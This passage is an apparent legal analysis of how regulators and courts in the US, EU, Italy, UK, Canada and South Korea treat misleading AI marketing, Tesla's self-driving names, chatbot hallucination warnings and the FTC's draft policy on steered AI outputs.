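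Like the FTC, the SEC has to show that a statement was false or misleading and that it was material, in this case to a reasonable investor. The statement must also be connected to an offer or sale of securities. Unlike the FTC, the SEC also has to prove fault. The fraud provision it used against Presto requires only negligence, a failure to take reasonable care. The main provision against Saniger requires proof that he knew his statements were false or recklessly disregarded the truth. In the criminal case, prosecutors have to prove intent beyond a reasonable doubt.

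Investor law also has no general rule requiring companies to substantiate their claims, but in practice it can come close to one. While all its units still ran on Hi Auto's technology, Presto had also claimed that they eliminated human order taking. In a footnote, the SEC found that Presto lacked an adequate basis for this claim because it did not know in detail how much human help Hi Auto's system needed, which is nearly the reasoning the FTC would have used.

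Investors and consumers are sometimes the same people. Delphia and Global Predictions, the two investment advisers that settled in March 2024, made their claims about AI to people who might hire them to manage money or give advice. Delphia had said that it used its clients' personal data to help AI pick investments, but the SEC said it did not. Weil's *Recent SEC and DOJ Enforcement Actions and Charges*, a law firm's review, also lists a case in which the SEC accused the chief executive of MoviePass, a cinema subscription service, of making false claims about the company's use of AI.

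The cases against Saniger were the first on AI washing under the second Trump administration, according to Debevoise's *The SEC and DOJ Signal Continued Focus on AI Washing* (2025). They also suggest that private startups are not exempt, since Nate was privately held. Gibson Dunn's *Securities Enforcement 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026) reports that the SEC now brings fewer cases and concentrates on fraud and manipulation. With those priorities, the SEC would probably still pursue staged demonstrations like those alleged at Nate. It may have less interest in a case like Presto's, which it settled as negligence six days before the change of administration.

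### Tesla's names and its warnings

Tesla sold driver assistance features under the names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability". Both can steer, brake and accelerate, but the driver must pay attention and be ready to take over. The legal question is whether a written warning about this can correct the impression the names create.

The California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) licenses manufacturers and dealers and can suspend a license over misleading advertising. It objected to the names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving" and to a sentence on Tesla's website about a system designed for trips "with no action required by the person in the driver's seat". Tesla's lawyer replied that the company had "clearly and consistently" explained that drivers must supervise the software, according to Insurance Journal's *California Regulator Puts Tesla Sales Suspension Order on Hold* (2025).

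After a five-day hearing in July 2025, administrative law judge Juliet Cox sided with the DMV. Electrek's *Tesla avoids 30-day California sales suspension after dropping misleading Autopilot marketing* (2026) quotes her finding that Tesla's naming followed "a long but unlawful tradition of intentionally using ambiguity to mislead consumers". Tesla had also argued that the DMV had known about the names since 2014 and 2016. The delay does not change what a new customer takes "Full Self-Driving" to mean, though a company with a decade-old brand may reasonably feel that the regulator should have objected sooner.

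Cox proposed suspending Tesla's manufacturing and dealer licenses for 30 days. The department adopted the findings in December 2025 but reduced the penalty, according to California DMV's *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law* (2025). It permanently stayed the manufacturing suspension and gave Tesla 60 days to address its use of the name "Autopilot" before the dealer suspension took effect. Tesla had already changed the other name to "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)". In February 2026 it avoided the suspension by dropping "Autopilot" from its California marketing, according to California DMV's *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension* (2026).

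Adding "(Supervised)" to "Full Self-Driving" puts the warning in the name, where a buyer will see it. The name is still odd, because the two terms conflict, but the DMV accepted it.

In a complaint dated February 13, 2026, Tesla asked a California court to overturn the ruling, arguing that the DMV had "wrongfully and baselessly" called it a false advertiser. Tesla also argues that the DMV did not prove the names had misled consumers, according to Electrek's *Tesla sues California DMV to reverse ‘Full Self-Driving’ false advertising ruling*. The FTC would not need such proof, but the California court has to decide the question under state law.

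In 2020, the Munich Regional Court ruled on similar advertising in a suit against Tesla by the Wettbewerbszentrale, a German association that polices unfair competition. The court held that "Autopilot" and phrases such as "full potential for autonomous driving" suggested that the cars could drive without human intervention. Tesla's website said that the driver had to supervise the system, but the court thought this was not clear enough to correct the impression. The judgment was open to appeal, so it did not settle German law. *Appeals Court Blocks Class Actions Over Tesla's Self-Driving Claims* (Claims Journal, October 2026) linked to a report that Tesla had dropped its "Self-Driving" branding to appease European regulators.

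Tesla's customers in California have had less success than the DMV. Thomas LoSavio paid $8,000 in early 2017 for the Enhanced Autopilot and Full Self-Driving packages. He says he relied on statements that Tesla's cars already had all the hardware they needed to drive themselves and that a Tesla would soon cross the country without human help. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California recounts the history of both statements in *In re Tesla Advanced Driver Assistance Systems Litigation* (2025).

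Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, announced in October 2016 that every new car had the hardware for "Level 5" autonomy, at which a car needs no driver anywhere. In 2024 Musk acknowledged that Tesla would have to upgrade the computers for many customers who had bought Full Self-Driving, which he predicted would be "painful and difficult". Tesla does not dispute that it has not delivered the cross-country capability it promised.

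In this case, Tesla suggested in its promotional materials that full self-driving would have to wait for testing and regulatory approval. LoSavio presented evidence that Tesla had not applied for approval in California to deploy a car at Level 3 or above, a necessary step toward a fully self-driving one. If that is right, this warning may have misled people who took it to mean that regulators were the only obstacle.

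In August 2025 Judge Rita Lin allowed thousands of California customers to sue as a group over Tesla's statement about its hardware. She inferred that nearly everyone who spent thousands of dollars on the software would have read about it on Tesla's website, because Tesla sells directly to the public and does not use conventional advertising. Lin compared the website to a product label, which courts assume most buyers see (Tushnet, 2025, *class certification partly granted in Tesla self-driving case*). She refused to make the same inference for the claim about a cross-country trip. Musk had more than 200 million Twitter followers, but one post about the trip had drawn only about 300 reactions and another about 2,000.

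On October 16, 2026, the federal appeals court in San Francisco threw out Lin's order. According to Claims Journal, the judges held that the plaintiffs had not shown every member of the group was exposed to the hardware statement. They did not decide whether the statement was false, and the case is still pending. But few people would hire a lawyer to recover $8,000, so losing the group claim could end the matter for most buyers.

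LoSavio might have avoided this problem with a claim about the name itself, because everyone who bought the "Full Self-Driving" package would have seen it. However, Lin had allowed the case to go ahead only on the hardware and cross-country statements. A claim about the name would also have made it easier for Tesla to rely on its warnings, since courts might expect someone who pays thousands of dollars for a feature to read the description.

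In December 2025, two weeks before the DMV announced its decision, Tesla's investors also lost in the same appeals court, which upheld the dismissal of their suit accusing Tesla and Musk of deceiving shareholders about the technology's capabilities and safety. *9th Circ. Tosses Tesla Investor Suit Over Self-Driving Tech* (Perera, 2025) reports that the investors had failed to identify any false statement on which they could sue. The ruling is compatible with the DMV's decision because the DMV only had to show that the advertising was misleading. Private investors have to set out in detail why each statement was false and what the company knew at the time, before they can demand its internal documents, and federal law protects many predictions about future products.

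| Forum | What it examined | How it treated the warning |
|---|---|---|
| California DMV | Product names and a description of the system | Too weak to correct the names |
| Munich court, 2020 | Names and phrases in online advertising | Not clear enough |
| California customers' suit | Statements about hardware and a cross-country trip | No decision yet |
| Investors' suit | Statements about capabilities and safety | Dismissed because investors had not identified an actionable false statement |

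So far, Tesla's warnings have failed where an authority or court directly considered the product names. That matches the FTC's longstanding rule that a company may not use fine print to correct a misleading headline. A product name is even harder to correct than a headline, because customers keep seeing it on their screens and receipts and use it in conversation without the warning.

### Work as good as a professional's

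Software that runs without hidden workers or a supervisor may still do a poor job. DoNotPay, an online subscription service, advertised itself as "the world's first robot lawyer" and promised that customers could sue for assault without a lawyer and generate "perfectly valid legal documents". In September 2024 the FTC alleged that DoNotPay had never tested whether its chatbot worked at the level of a human lawyer and had not hired lawyers to check the quality and accuracy of its legal features. Another feature was supposed to find legal violations on a small company's website using only an email address.

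DoNotPay settled without admitting wrongdoing, and the FTC made the order final in early 2025. The company had to pay $193,000 and warn people who subscribed between 2021 and 2023 about the limits of its legal features. The order bars the company from claiming that its service performs like a human professional unless it has evidence.

Log files could prove that no lawyer had touched a document, but not that the document was any good. A fair test of this kind of claim would be to give the same tasks to lawyers and to the software, then have other lawyers grade the results without knowing who wrote them. If each side wrote 200 demand letters and the graders approved about 90% of both sets, the margin of error on the difference would be almost 6 percentage points, so the software could still be noticeably worse. The result would also apply only to demand letters, while the term "robot lawyer"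 suggests that the software can do all of a lawyer's work.

AI has improved greatly since DoNotPay made its claims, and a current model might do well on such a test. A seller would still have to test its own product before advertising the result, because a strong model can perform badly with poor instructions or outdated legal information.

The FTC had an easier standard to work with in its case against accessiBe, which sells the plug-in accessWidget. The company claimed that the plug-in used AI to make any website comply within 48 hours with the Web Content Accessibility Guidelines, an international standard for making websites usable by people with disabilities. The FTC alleged in January 2025 that accessWidget had failed to make basic parts of some customers' websites comply, including menus, headings, tables and images.

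The guidelines are public, so an outsider can check a page against them without seeing accessiBe's records. accessiBe had promised compliance for "any website", so a single failure would contradict its claim. But applying some of the guidelines requires judgment. A screen reader, which reads a page aloud to a blind user, needs a text description of each meaningful image. Software might describe a photo as "a woman at a desk" when the user needs to know that she is the doctor whose appointments the page offers. A person may have to check whether the description serves its purpose.

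The FTC also alleged that accessiBe had presented articles and reviews as independent opinions without disclosing its connections to their authors. The company agreed to pay $1 million, and the FTC finalized the order in April 2025. accessiBe may no longer claim that its automated products can make or keep any website compliant unless it has evidence to support the claim.

Companies can often improve an AI product by adding people, which isn't deceptive if they disclose it. DoNotPay could have hired lawyers to review its documents, and accessiBe could have had specialists check its customers' websites. But it is deceptive for a company to take credit for the quality that people provide while claiming not to need them. In January 2022 a Presto executive told a colleague that accuracy could reach "95% or more with humans", which may well have been true, but the company later told investors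 that its product eliminated human order taking.

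## How do European and other authorities handle the same claims?

The Munich court that ruled against Tesla's "Autopilot" advertising applied a German statute, but much of German advertising law follows European Union rules. For sales to consumers, those rules are in the *Unfair Commercial Practices Directive* (2005). The directive binds companies only through national law, which each member state writes for itself, and each state decides who enforces it. In Italy a national authority does this, while in Germany competitors and associations bring most cases to court.

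The current text, which the European Union consolidated in September 2026, expressly counts digital services and digital content as products, so it covers chatbot subscriptions.

### The average consumer

The FTC can hold a seller to a meaning that only a significant minority of reasonable consumers take from an ad. European authorities instead consider the average consumer, who is "reasonably well-informed and reasonably observant and circumspect". The directive's preamble says this "is not a statistical test", so a judge can decide without a survey how a typical consumer would react, based on experience and earlier rulings of the EU's Court of Justice.

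If a company aims an ad at a particular group, the authority judges the ad by what an average member of that group would understand. For a homework chatbot advertised to twelve-year-olds, that is an average twelve-year-old. Advertisers may still exaggerate in ways that nobody would take literally, an exception that resembles puffery.

### Misleading actions and omissions

To commit a misleading action, a trader must give consumers false information, or present accurate information deceptively, about a subject listed in Article 6. This must also be likely to cause the average consumer to make a "transactional decision", such as buying or keeping a product, that they would not have made otherwise.

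The list in Article 6 includes a product's benefits, risks, expected results and test results. A European authority could therefore call Workado's 98.3% accuracy figure misleading to buyers who wanted to check marketing copy, even though the figure was correct for academic abstracts.

Under Article 6, a company that advertises that it follows a code of conduct and then breaks it can also commit a misleading action, but only if the commitment was firm and verifiable. A promise to publish an annual audit would qualify, while a promise to "strive for fairness" probably would not.

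A misleading omission leaves out information that the average consumer needs to make an informed decision. Hiding that information, or giving it unclearly, ambiguously or late, also counts as a misleading omission. This rule could apply to a bookkeeping service that advertises automation and mentions its human clerks only in the terms of service.

As in the United States, an authority can order a company to stop without proving that the company meant to deceive anyone or that a customer lost money. The directive does not cover statements aimed mainly at investors, so Presto's registration statements would fall under other laws.

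### Who has to prove what

Under Article 12, national courts and authorities must have the power to require a trader to prove that a factual claim is accurate, if that seems appropriate in the particular case. If the trader provides no evidence or too little, the court or authority may treat the claim as inaccurate.

In practice, Article 12 works much like the American substantiation rule, because the authority does not have to test the product itself. But it concerns evidence that a trader produces during a case and, unlike the American rule, does not explicitly require the evidence to have existed before the ad appeared. A company that first tested its product months after it began advertising could at least argue that a good result proves the claim. An authority might answer that a careful trader would have tested first, since the directive also requires "professional diligence".

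The 2005 text required only that penalties be "effective, proportionate and dissuasive". Under a 2019 amendment, when authorities from several countries act together against a widespread violation, the maximum fine must be at least 4% of the company's annual turnover in those countries. The amendment also gave harmed consumers a right to remedies such as compensation or a price reduction.

### Advertising to businesses

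Unlike Section 5, which also protects business customers, the EU directive protects only people who buy for purposes outside their trade or profession. Businesses are protected by a separate directive on misleading and comparative advertising, last codified in 2006. It bans advertising that deceives its audience and is likely to affect their economic behavior or harm a competitor. Courts can also demand evidence under this directive.

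This law sets only a minimum standard against misleading ads, so member states may protect businesses more strictly, which makes the outcome less predictable for many AI vendors. Aon, for example, addressed most of its claims about its hiring tests to employers, and two member states might treat those claims differently.

Comparisons with competitors must meet the same conditions throughout the EU. The European Commission's overview of the rules, *Unfair commercial practices directive*, notes that these conditions also apply to consumer advertising. A comparison must be objective and concern features that are material, relevant, verifiable and representative. The claim "Less biased than other hiring tools" would be hard to defend without naming the measure and testing the other tools. A competitor could at least check a claim such as "Our false positive rate for women is half that of product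 X."

### Italy's cases about chatbot errors

Italy's competition authority, the AGCM, also enforces consumer law, and it has used the rules on omissions against AI companies. In April 2025 it opened an investigation of the Chinese company DeepSeek. The complaint was that DeepSeek had not warned users clearly enough that its chatbot can invent things, not that it had promised accurate answers.

DeepSeek did have a notice telling users that they were dealing with an AI system and that its replies were "for reference only", but the notice was not in Italian, according to *Transparency of information and generative artificial intelligence*, an article from GALA, an alliance of advertising lawyers. DeepSeek argued that nobody in the industry knows how to eliminate hallucinations and that it was already working to reduce them.

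AGCOM's *Delibera 273/25/CONS* (2025), a decision by the Italian communications regulator, records the AGCM's reasoning that, without a proper warning, people would choose DeepSeek over its competitors in the mistaken belief that they could fully rely on its answers, and that this choice counts as a commercial decision. AGCOM's *Delibera 80/26/CONS* (2026) records that the AGCM applied the same reasoning to free services in a later case. This matters for chatbots because many of their users never pay.

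The AGCM closed the DeepSeek case in December 2025 by accepting commitments from the company, an outcome made public the next month and covered in Reuters' *Italy closes probe into DeepSeek* (2026). DeepSeek had 90 days to make these changes:

- a permanent Italian banner below the chat box, telling users to check answers for inaccuracies, and the same warning on the sign-up page
- an extra warning inside answers about medical, legal or financial subjects
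- an Italian translation of its terms and conditions
- technical work to reduce hallucinations, including better filtering of training data and access to reliable outside sources

The last item concerns the product itself, not just its advertising, and is the hardest to enforce. PPC Land's *Italy forces DeepSeek, Mistral and Nova AI to warn users about hallucinations* (2026), a marketing trade press report, notes that DeepSeek only has to report that it has taken the measures, not show that its error rate has fallen.

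Two similar cases ended the same way in 2026. The French company Mistral agreed to put a warning in its chatbot, Le Chat, and to translate its whole website, including the help center. NOVA AI, a Turkish service that gives access to several companies' chatbots, agreed to warn about errors and to explain that it does not combine or process the chatbots' answers. The AGCM had objected that consumers could not tell whether they were buying a new AI system or a single interface to existing ones.

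AGCM stresses in its press release on all three cases, *The Italian Competition Authority secures transparent information on “hallucination” risks* (2026), that it found no infringement. The companies paid no fines, but their commitments are binding. PPC Land reports that a company that breaks them risks a fine of €10,000 to €10 million and, for repeated violations, a suspension of business for up to 30 days.

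Because the companies settled, no court has tested the AGCM's theory. An obvious objection is that someone who is "reasonably well-informed" may already know that chatbots make mistakes, in which case the missing warning doesn't affect their decisions. This objection was probably weaker in early 2025, when DeepSeek and Le Chat became popular, than it is now. It is probably also weaker for legal or medical questions, where a confidently worded wrong answer is hard to recognize. It is also unclear how many people still notice a banner after seeing it for a week.

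AGCOM raised a different objection, that the chatbots were a kind of search engine and therefore fell under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online intermediaries, which AGCOM helps to enforce. The AGCM replied that a chatbot writes its own answers and that consumer law applies in any case. AGCOM declined in all three cases to give an opinion and reserved the right to act on its own, so an AI company in Italy may have to answer to both authorities.

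The AGCM has since opened more cases. *Antitrust* (Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor, November 16, 2026) describes a new proceeding against Use AI, which also sells one subscription to many chatbots. The alleged problems include obstacles to cancellation and poor information about hallucinations, usage limits and the conversion of free trials into paid subscriptions. The AGCM has 270 days to finish. *Antitrust indaga su aumento prezzo per il servizio 'Microsoft 365'* (Sky TG24, 2026) covers an investigation of Microsoft that concerns price rather than accuracy. The AGCM suspects that when Microsoft announced a higher subscription price, it did not make clear enough that it had added AI services to the package.

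### Accuracy figures under the AI Act

None of these rules requires a company to publish an error rate. The EU's 2024 AI Act goes further for systems it classifies as high-risk, including software that screens job applicants, assesses people's creditworthiness or identifies people at a distance by their faces.

Under Article 15 of the EU AI Act, the provider of a high-risk AI system must declare in the instructions for use the system's level of accuracy and the metrics used to measure it. Under Article 13, the instructions must also describe known circumstances that could affect accuracy and, when appropriate, how the system performs for particular groups of people.

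These duties were to apply to the uses above from August 2026, but changes to the law that year postponed them to December 2, 2027. For AI in products that other EU safety laws cover, such as lifts, the date is now August 2, 2028.

The declarations could make misleading advertising much easier to prove. A European vendor of hiring software will have to give its customers instructions much like the document that the ACLU used against Aon. If those instructions show that the software wrongly rejects women twice as often as men, an advertisement calling it "unbiased" would contradict the vendor's own figures.

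But the law does not set one measure of accuracy or fairness for every system, so a vendor could still emphasize whichever measure makes its product look best, unless technical standards or an authority require others. The instructions also go to the business that uses the system, not to the applicants the system rejects.

These rules would not cover many of the products in the American cases. The AI Act does not treat software as high-risk merely because it confirms that someone is who they claim to be, so a face scanner on a front door may need no declaration. A program that summarizes hospital records might need one, depending on whether it counts as a medical device that requires outside assessment.

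### Evidence before the ad: Britain and Canada

The United Kingdom kept much of the EU's consumer law after Brexit, including the "average consumer" test, but it has changed how the law is enforced. The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) used to need a court to find that a company had broken consumer law. Since April 6, 2025, under the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act, the CMA can decide this itself and fine the company up to 10% of its worldwide turnover. The first eight investigations it opened under these powers, in November 2025, concerned online pricing and sales tactics, not claims about AI.

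The Advertising Standards Authority (ASA), which the advertising industry funds, handles most everyday complaints about British ads. Its code is closer to American law than the EU directive is, because an advertiser must hold documentary evidence for an objective claim before publishing it. The code also protects business readers, so a claim such as "unbiased hiring decisions" would need evidence even if only employers saw it. The ASA cannot fine advertisers, but it publishes its rulings, asks media companies not to carry the ad, and can refer advertisers to public authorities if they refuse to comply.

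Canada's Competition Act requires companies to base any public claim about a product's performance or effectiveness on an "adequate and proper test", and it puts the burden of proof on the company. The maximum penalty for a corporation is the greater of C$10 million (C$15 million for repeat violations) and three times the benefit from the conduct. If the benefit can't reasonably be determined, 3% of worldwide revenue replaces the amount based on it.

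In Canada, a company can be penalized for a performance claim that is not false or misleading if it did not test the claim before making it. Rogers advertised that customers of its Chatr brand would have "fewer dropped calls" than customers of new competitors. In 2013 an Ontario court found that the claim was not false or misleading. But in some cities Rogers had not tested its network against the competitors' networks before making the claim, and the court later ordered it to pay C$500,000. By the same logic, a Canadian seller of AI software could be liable for a true accuracy figure if it tested the software only after publishing the figure.

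### South Korea's rules on AI washing

South Korea has gone further than most countries in writing rules for AI advertising. Between May and July 2025, the Korea Fair Trade Commission (KFTC) searched large shopping sites for appliances and electronics with doubtful AI labels. It found 20 suspected cases, many involving simple sensors, and the sellers voluntarily corrected or deleted the ads (MLex, 2025).

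A new rule on proof followed, and took effect on September 3, 2026, according to MLex's *South Korea requires businesses to substantiate AI-related advertising claims* (2026). Korean law already put the burden of proof on advertisers, but the old rule did not mention AI. Chambers' *KFTC amends regulations and guidelines on AI-related advertising* (2026), an article by a Korean law firm, describes the procedure as the KFTC proposed it in June. A company should have its evidence before it advertises. When the KFTC asks for it, the company has 15 days to send it and can get up to 15 more for reasons such as a fire or bankruptcy. If it misses the deadline and keeps running the ad, the KFTC can suspend the ad until the proof arrives.

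The KFTC's 15-day deadline is short compared with the American cases, in which the ads had often run for years before the FTC acted. It also makes it hard for a company to start testing after a complaint. A company could run a small accuracy test in 15 days, but not the 300,000 trials needed to support a claim of "fewer than 1 in 100,000". The KFTC lists "safer through artificial intelligence (AI) technology" as an example of a claim that needs proof.

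In October 2026 the KFTC also published draft guidelines on AI washing, which would not be binding. 양 (2026) explains in *무늬만 AI 제품, 부당광고 될 수도…공정위, ‘AI 워싱’ 기준 마련*, an article in the Korean business newspaper Herald Business, that under the draft a function that only reacts to a sensor or follows fixed rules generally does not count as AI, while one that learns or makes inferences may. This distinction would have helped in a dispute like the one over Nate's "bots", though the parties could still disagree about what counts as "inference". Under the draft, a company can also mislead customers about real AI by hiding its limits, for example by not mentioning that a robot vacuum's AI functions require an app.

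The same article contains some of the best evidence that the word "AI" affects what people buy. In a November 2025 survey by the Korea Consumer Agency, 57.9% of respondents said they would pay more for a product with AI than for an ordinary one. They were willing to pay 21% extra on average. People often overstate what they would pay, but even a much smaller premium would give sellers a reason to label their products "AI".

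The largest Korean case so far concerns nine iPhone 16 AI features that Apple advertised before they existed. KFTC investigators accuse the company of not adequately disclosing that the features' release dates were uncertain. According to *Apple Korea faces potential $50 mil. fine over 'deceptive' iPhone AI ads* (Lee, 2026), Apple advertised that Siri would understand a user's personal context in Korean from early April 2025. The feature arrived in October 2026, about 18 months late. The investigators recommended a fine, which could reach 67 billion won (about $50 million), or 2% of the related sales. The commission has not yet ruled, and Apple has six weeks from receiving the investigators' report to respond.

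### "Zero gender or racial bias" under EU law

IntelliVision made this promise on a website for manufacturers and other large buyers, so in Europe the rules on advertising to businesses would apply. The applicable rules could be different if its parent company repeated the promise on a web page selling the home security system to European families.

An authority would first consider what the average buyer takes the phrase to mean. Few homeowners know what a false positive rate is, so they would probably expect the scanner to work equally well for everyone in the house and to keep strangers out equally well, whatever their sex or race. Read this way, the phrase is a claim about the results to expect from the product, which is one of the subjects on the directive's list. "Zero" is also too precise to count as an obvious exaggeration.

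Next, the authority would consider whether the claim was likely to affect a purchase. A family with dark skin might well have chosen another system if it had known about the differences NIST measured. The FTC could presume that such an express claim matters to buyers. The directive contains no similar presumption, but the likely effect on a purchase should not be difficult to show here.

The authority could then demand evidence. IntelliVision allegedly had no tests that supported its claim, so the authority could treat the claim as inaccurate without running its own tests. The result would be much the same as in the United States.

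The two systems could disagree about a harder case, such as a lender that advertises its automated loan decisions as having "zero racial bias". Suppose some customers have conflicting statistical definitions in mind, but most take the phrase to mean that the lender will not treat them worse because of their race. Under Ferguson's approach, the lender would have to support all of these readings, which is generally impossible. A European court that looks for the typical reaction might hold the lender only to what most customers understood. The lender might then be able to prove its claim, although "treat them worse" is not a precise standard.

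Relying on this would be unsafe. The court could decide that the lender's method of measuring bias is material information and that the lender described it ambiguously, which is a misleading omission. The directive also lets countries set stricter rules for financial services.

Authorities could differ more in how they penalize these claims than in whether they find them unlawful. IntelliVision would face civil penalties only if it broke the FTC's order, whereas an authority such as the AGCM can fine a company for a first violation.

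## Can an AI company be held to a promise of political neutrality?

Prager University, a conservative group that makes short educational videos, sued Google after its subsidiary YouTube hid some of the videos behind a filter for sensitive content and barred others from carrying ads. One of its claims was that YouTube had falsely advertised itself as a place for free expression. A federal appeals court rejected that claim in 2020. *Comments of TechFreedom* (Szóka, Jung and Boulton, 2026), a filing by a technology think tank, quotes the court's conclusion that "YouTube's braggadocio about its commitment to free speech" was opinion. Nobody can prove that a statement such as "everyone deserves to have a voice" is false.

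Prager had sued under the Lanham Act, but the FTC took a similar view in 2004, when the liberal group MoveOn.org complained that Fox News's slogan "Fair and Balanced" was deceptive. The FTC's chairman, Timothy Muris, declined to act, saying he saw "no way to evaluate this petition without evaluating the content of the news".

Both examples involved vague language. If YouTube had promised that its reviewers never considered a video's politics, a court could have compared the promise with the reviewers' instructions and emails.

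### Officials demand neutral chatbots

In July 2025 Andrew Bailey, then Missouri's attorney general, demanded internal documents from Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Meta. He complained that their chatbots, when asked to rank the last five presidents on antisemitism, had put Donald Trump last. He suggested that such answers could violate the state's consumer protection law, because the companies presented their chatbots as sources of fact. But according to press reports, Microsoft's chatbot had declined to rank anyone. No lawsuit seems to have followed.

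Bailey treated a chatbot's ranking as the deceptive statement. That theory is weak because such a ranking is a matter of judgment, and one answer is little evidence of how a company designed its product.

As the FTC's chairman, Ferguson has focused more on what companies lead their users to expect. In August 2025 he sent Google's parent company a warning letter about reports that Gmail was sending Republican fundraising emails to spam while letting Democratic ones through. Google replied that its filters ignore politics and rely on signals such as whether users mark a message as spam. In February 2026 Ferguson sent Apple a similar warning about the choice of news outlets in Apple News, and neither letter brought charges.

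The federal government has also used its purchasing power to demand neutrality. In July 2025 Trump ordered agencies to buy only language models that are "truth-seeking" and ideologically neutral, and that December the White House issued a memo on how to carry out the order. Szóka and colleagues quote a contract clause, proposed in June 2026, that would require a model to be a "neutral, nonpartisan tool" and bar the contractor from intentionally building partisan judgments into the model's outputs.

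A government that buys software can ask for such a promise like any other customer. But Szóka and colleagues point out that the promise would be of limited use to the FTC. The agency presumes that express claims are material on the assumption that the company chose to make them, and a contractor that has to promise neutrality did not choose to. The presumption should still apply if the company repeats the promise on its website for consumers.

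### What the FTC proposed

In December 2025, Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which gave the FTC 90 days to explain when state laws that require changes to AI's "truthful outputs" conflict with Section 5. The agency published a draft policy statement, approved 2–0, on July 1, 2026, almost four months late.

Inside Privacy's *FTC Seeks Comment on Proposed Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy* (2026) contrasts the draft statement, which concerns what developers design their products to do, with the FTC's earlier AI work, which mostly concerned claims about what products could do. The FTC starts from marketing, arguing that AI companies tell customers, expressly or by implication, that their systems aim for the best output that technology and resources allow. One of its examples is Anthropic's description of its chatbot Claude as providing information "grounded in evidence". The FTC concludes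 that consumers reasonably expect accuracy unless a company tells them otherwise.

A company breaks that expectation by "steering", the FTC's word for designing a system to serve an aim other than the one its users expect. The draft's main example is a developer that secretly trains a model to distort factual answers to correct what it sees as "historical injustices". The developer's reasons do not matter. *FTC Proposes Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy Under State AI Laws*, a summary by the law firm Steptoe, lists public pressure, the developer's own politics and compliance with state law among the reasons the FTC mentions.

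In its draft, the FTC accepts that a system may have several aims. Users may expect a chatbot to balance accuracy with clarity and succinctness, or may ask for entertainment instead, according to a passage quoted in Zweifel-Keegan's *A view from DC*. The draft also excuses hallucinations that result from the limits of the technology, and it exempts cybersecurity restrictions and refusals to produce content that the First Amendment does not protect.

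A company can lawfully steer its system if it clearly tells users so in a prominent and persistent notice. Steptoe notes that the FTC gives little guidance on what counts as adequate notice.

The FTC's draft would not make it illegal to sell a left-wing or right-wing chatbot. *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction* (Moriarty, 2026) explains that the draft's legal analysis covers statements about AI models, not statements by them. Under this theory, the FTC could not sue merely because a chatbot ranked a president last.

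The FTC does not appear to have adopted its *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026). Comments closed on July 31, and at the end of August the official record still listed the statement as a proposal with no effective date. Even a final version would not be binding. Sayyed, who used to direct the FTC's policy planning office, notes that a court would interpret Section 5 for itself.

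### The case for the proposal

In February 2024 Google's Gemini produced pictures of racially diverse German soldiers when users asked for soldiers from 1943. Google explained that it had tuned the feature to show a range of people and had failed to allow for requests where a range was clearly wrong. It had built the product to pursue a goal that users hadn't asked for, without telling them, which is close to what the FTC describes.

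Those pictures were obviously wrong, but steering in text can be much harder to notice. A user who asks about a tax proposal sees one answer and cannot tell whether the developer told the model to leave out certain sources. Hidden steering resembles the secret payments behind LendEDU's loan rankings in this respect. Sayyed rejects much of the draft but agrees that people who rely on AI for important decisions deserve to know if its designers had a materially different aim.

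The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a national security think tank, calls the draft an important step but wants it to go further. FDD's *Regarding the Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy* (2026) describes "model grooming", in which foreign governments publish large amounts of material online so that AI systems learn from it or cite it. The filing cites a 2026 *Nature* study on state control of the media, and reports that language models cover countries with little press freedom more favorably. FDD wants companies to tell users when an answer relies heavily on such sources, and to keep records of their data to support claims of accuracy.

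The request for records fits the substantiation rule well. The request for labels fits the draft less well, because a developer whose model has absorbed propaganda from the open web has not deliberately steered its answers. Customers may still get slanted answers, so the FTC leaves out a lot by focusing on what developers intend.

### Does the marketing promise this much?

The FTC's evidence that consumers trust AI includes a claim that they accept its outputs without further checking more than 90% of the time. Szóka and colleagues traced this claim to a *Forbes* article about Anthropic's research, which found that users checked facts in 8.7% of conversations with Claude. That figure may leave out people who checked facts elsewhere without telling Claude, and it doesn't show what people believe about how Anthropic trained Claude.

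The FTC has rejected a similar argument before. Moriarty recalls its *International Harvester* case, about tractors that could spray hot fuel on their drivers. FTC staff argued that selling a tractor implies that it is reasonably safe, so silence about the danger was deceptive. The commissioners rejected that argument because it would expand deception "virtually without limits". They relied instead on the separate ban on unfair practices, which requires substantial injury to consumers. The FTC takes no position on unfairness in the AI draft, and it would be hard to show that an unwelcome political answer caused that kind of injury.

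Moriarty also points out that the new theory could apply broadly. Users may equally expect a chatbot to recommend products without favoring advertisers, or to have been trained only on lawfully acquired data. If marketing an AI system as helpful implies these things too, a future FTC could bring many cases that the current one did not intend.

### No neutral default

*Truth Isn't a Factory Setting* (2026), a critique by the law firm ZwillGen, disputes the idea that a model is naturally accurate and that developers then suppress its accuracy. A language model learns to predict text from conflicting sources, so developers have to steer it through further training and instructions to make it accurate. The no-free-lunch theorems support a more general version of this point, since no system can learn without assumptions.

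No AI system is "unaltered," but a company can still deceive people about how its system behaves. To show deception, the FTC only needs to compare the product with what the company led people to expect, and sometimes a developer's own records will show the difference. In February 2025, users discovered an instruction telling Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, to ignore sources saying that Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. xAI removed the instruction and said that an employee had added it without approval.

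The example also shows what a case might look like, because xAI advertises Grok as "truth-seeking". That slogan alone is probably puffery. But if xAI had also promised that it never told Grok which politicians to protect, the line of text in the example would have contradicted that promise, regardless of how language models behave by default.

### No agreed "best" answer

Under the draft, a company may deceive users if it designs a system "to intentionally produce a worse output in service of another objective". To apply this test, someone has to decide which output is worse. ZwillGen asked three chatbots to name the three most influential Americans of the 20th century, a question with more than one acceptable answer. Each chatbot chose Franklin Roosevelt and Martin Luther King, but ChatGPT added Albert Einstein while Claude and Gemini added Henry Ford.

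Even on questions with one right answer, developers must choose how often a model should guess. Suppose a model can either answer 100 hard questions and get 70 right, or answer only the 60 it is most likely to get right and get 57 right. The second approach is more accurate, at 95%, but the first gives more correct answers. Users might reasonably prefer either. This also weakens the FTC's distinction between steering and hallucination, because setting a model to guess more often is a design choice that produces more false statements.

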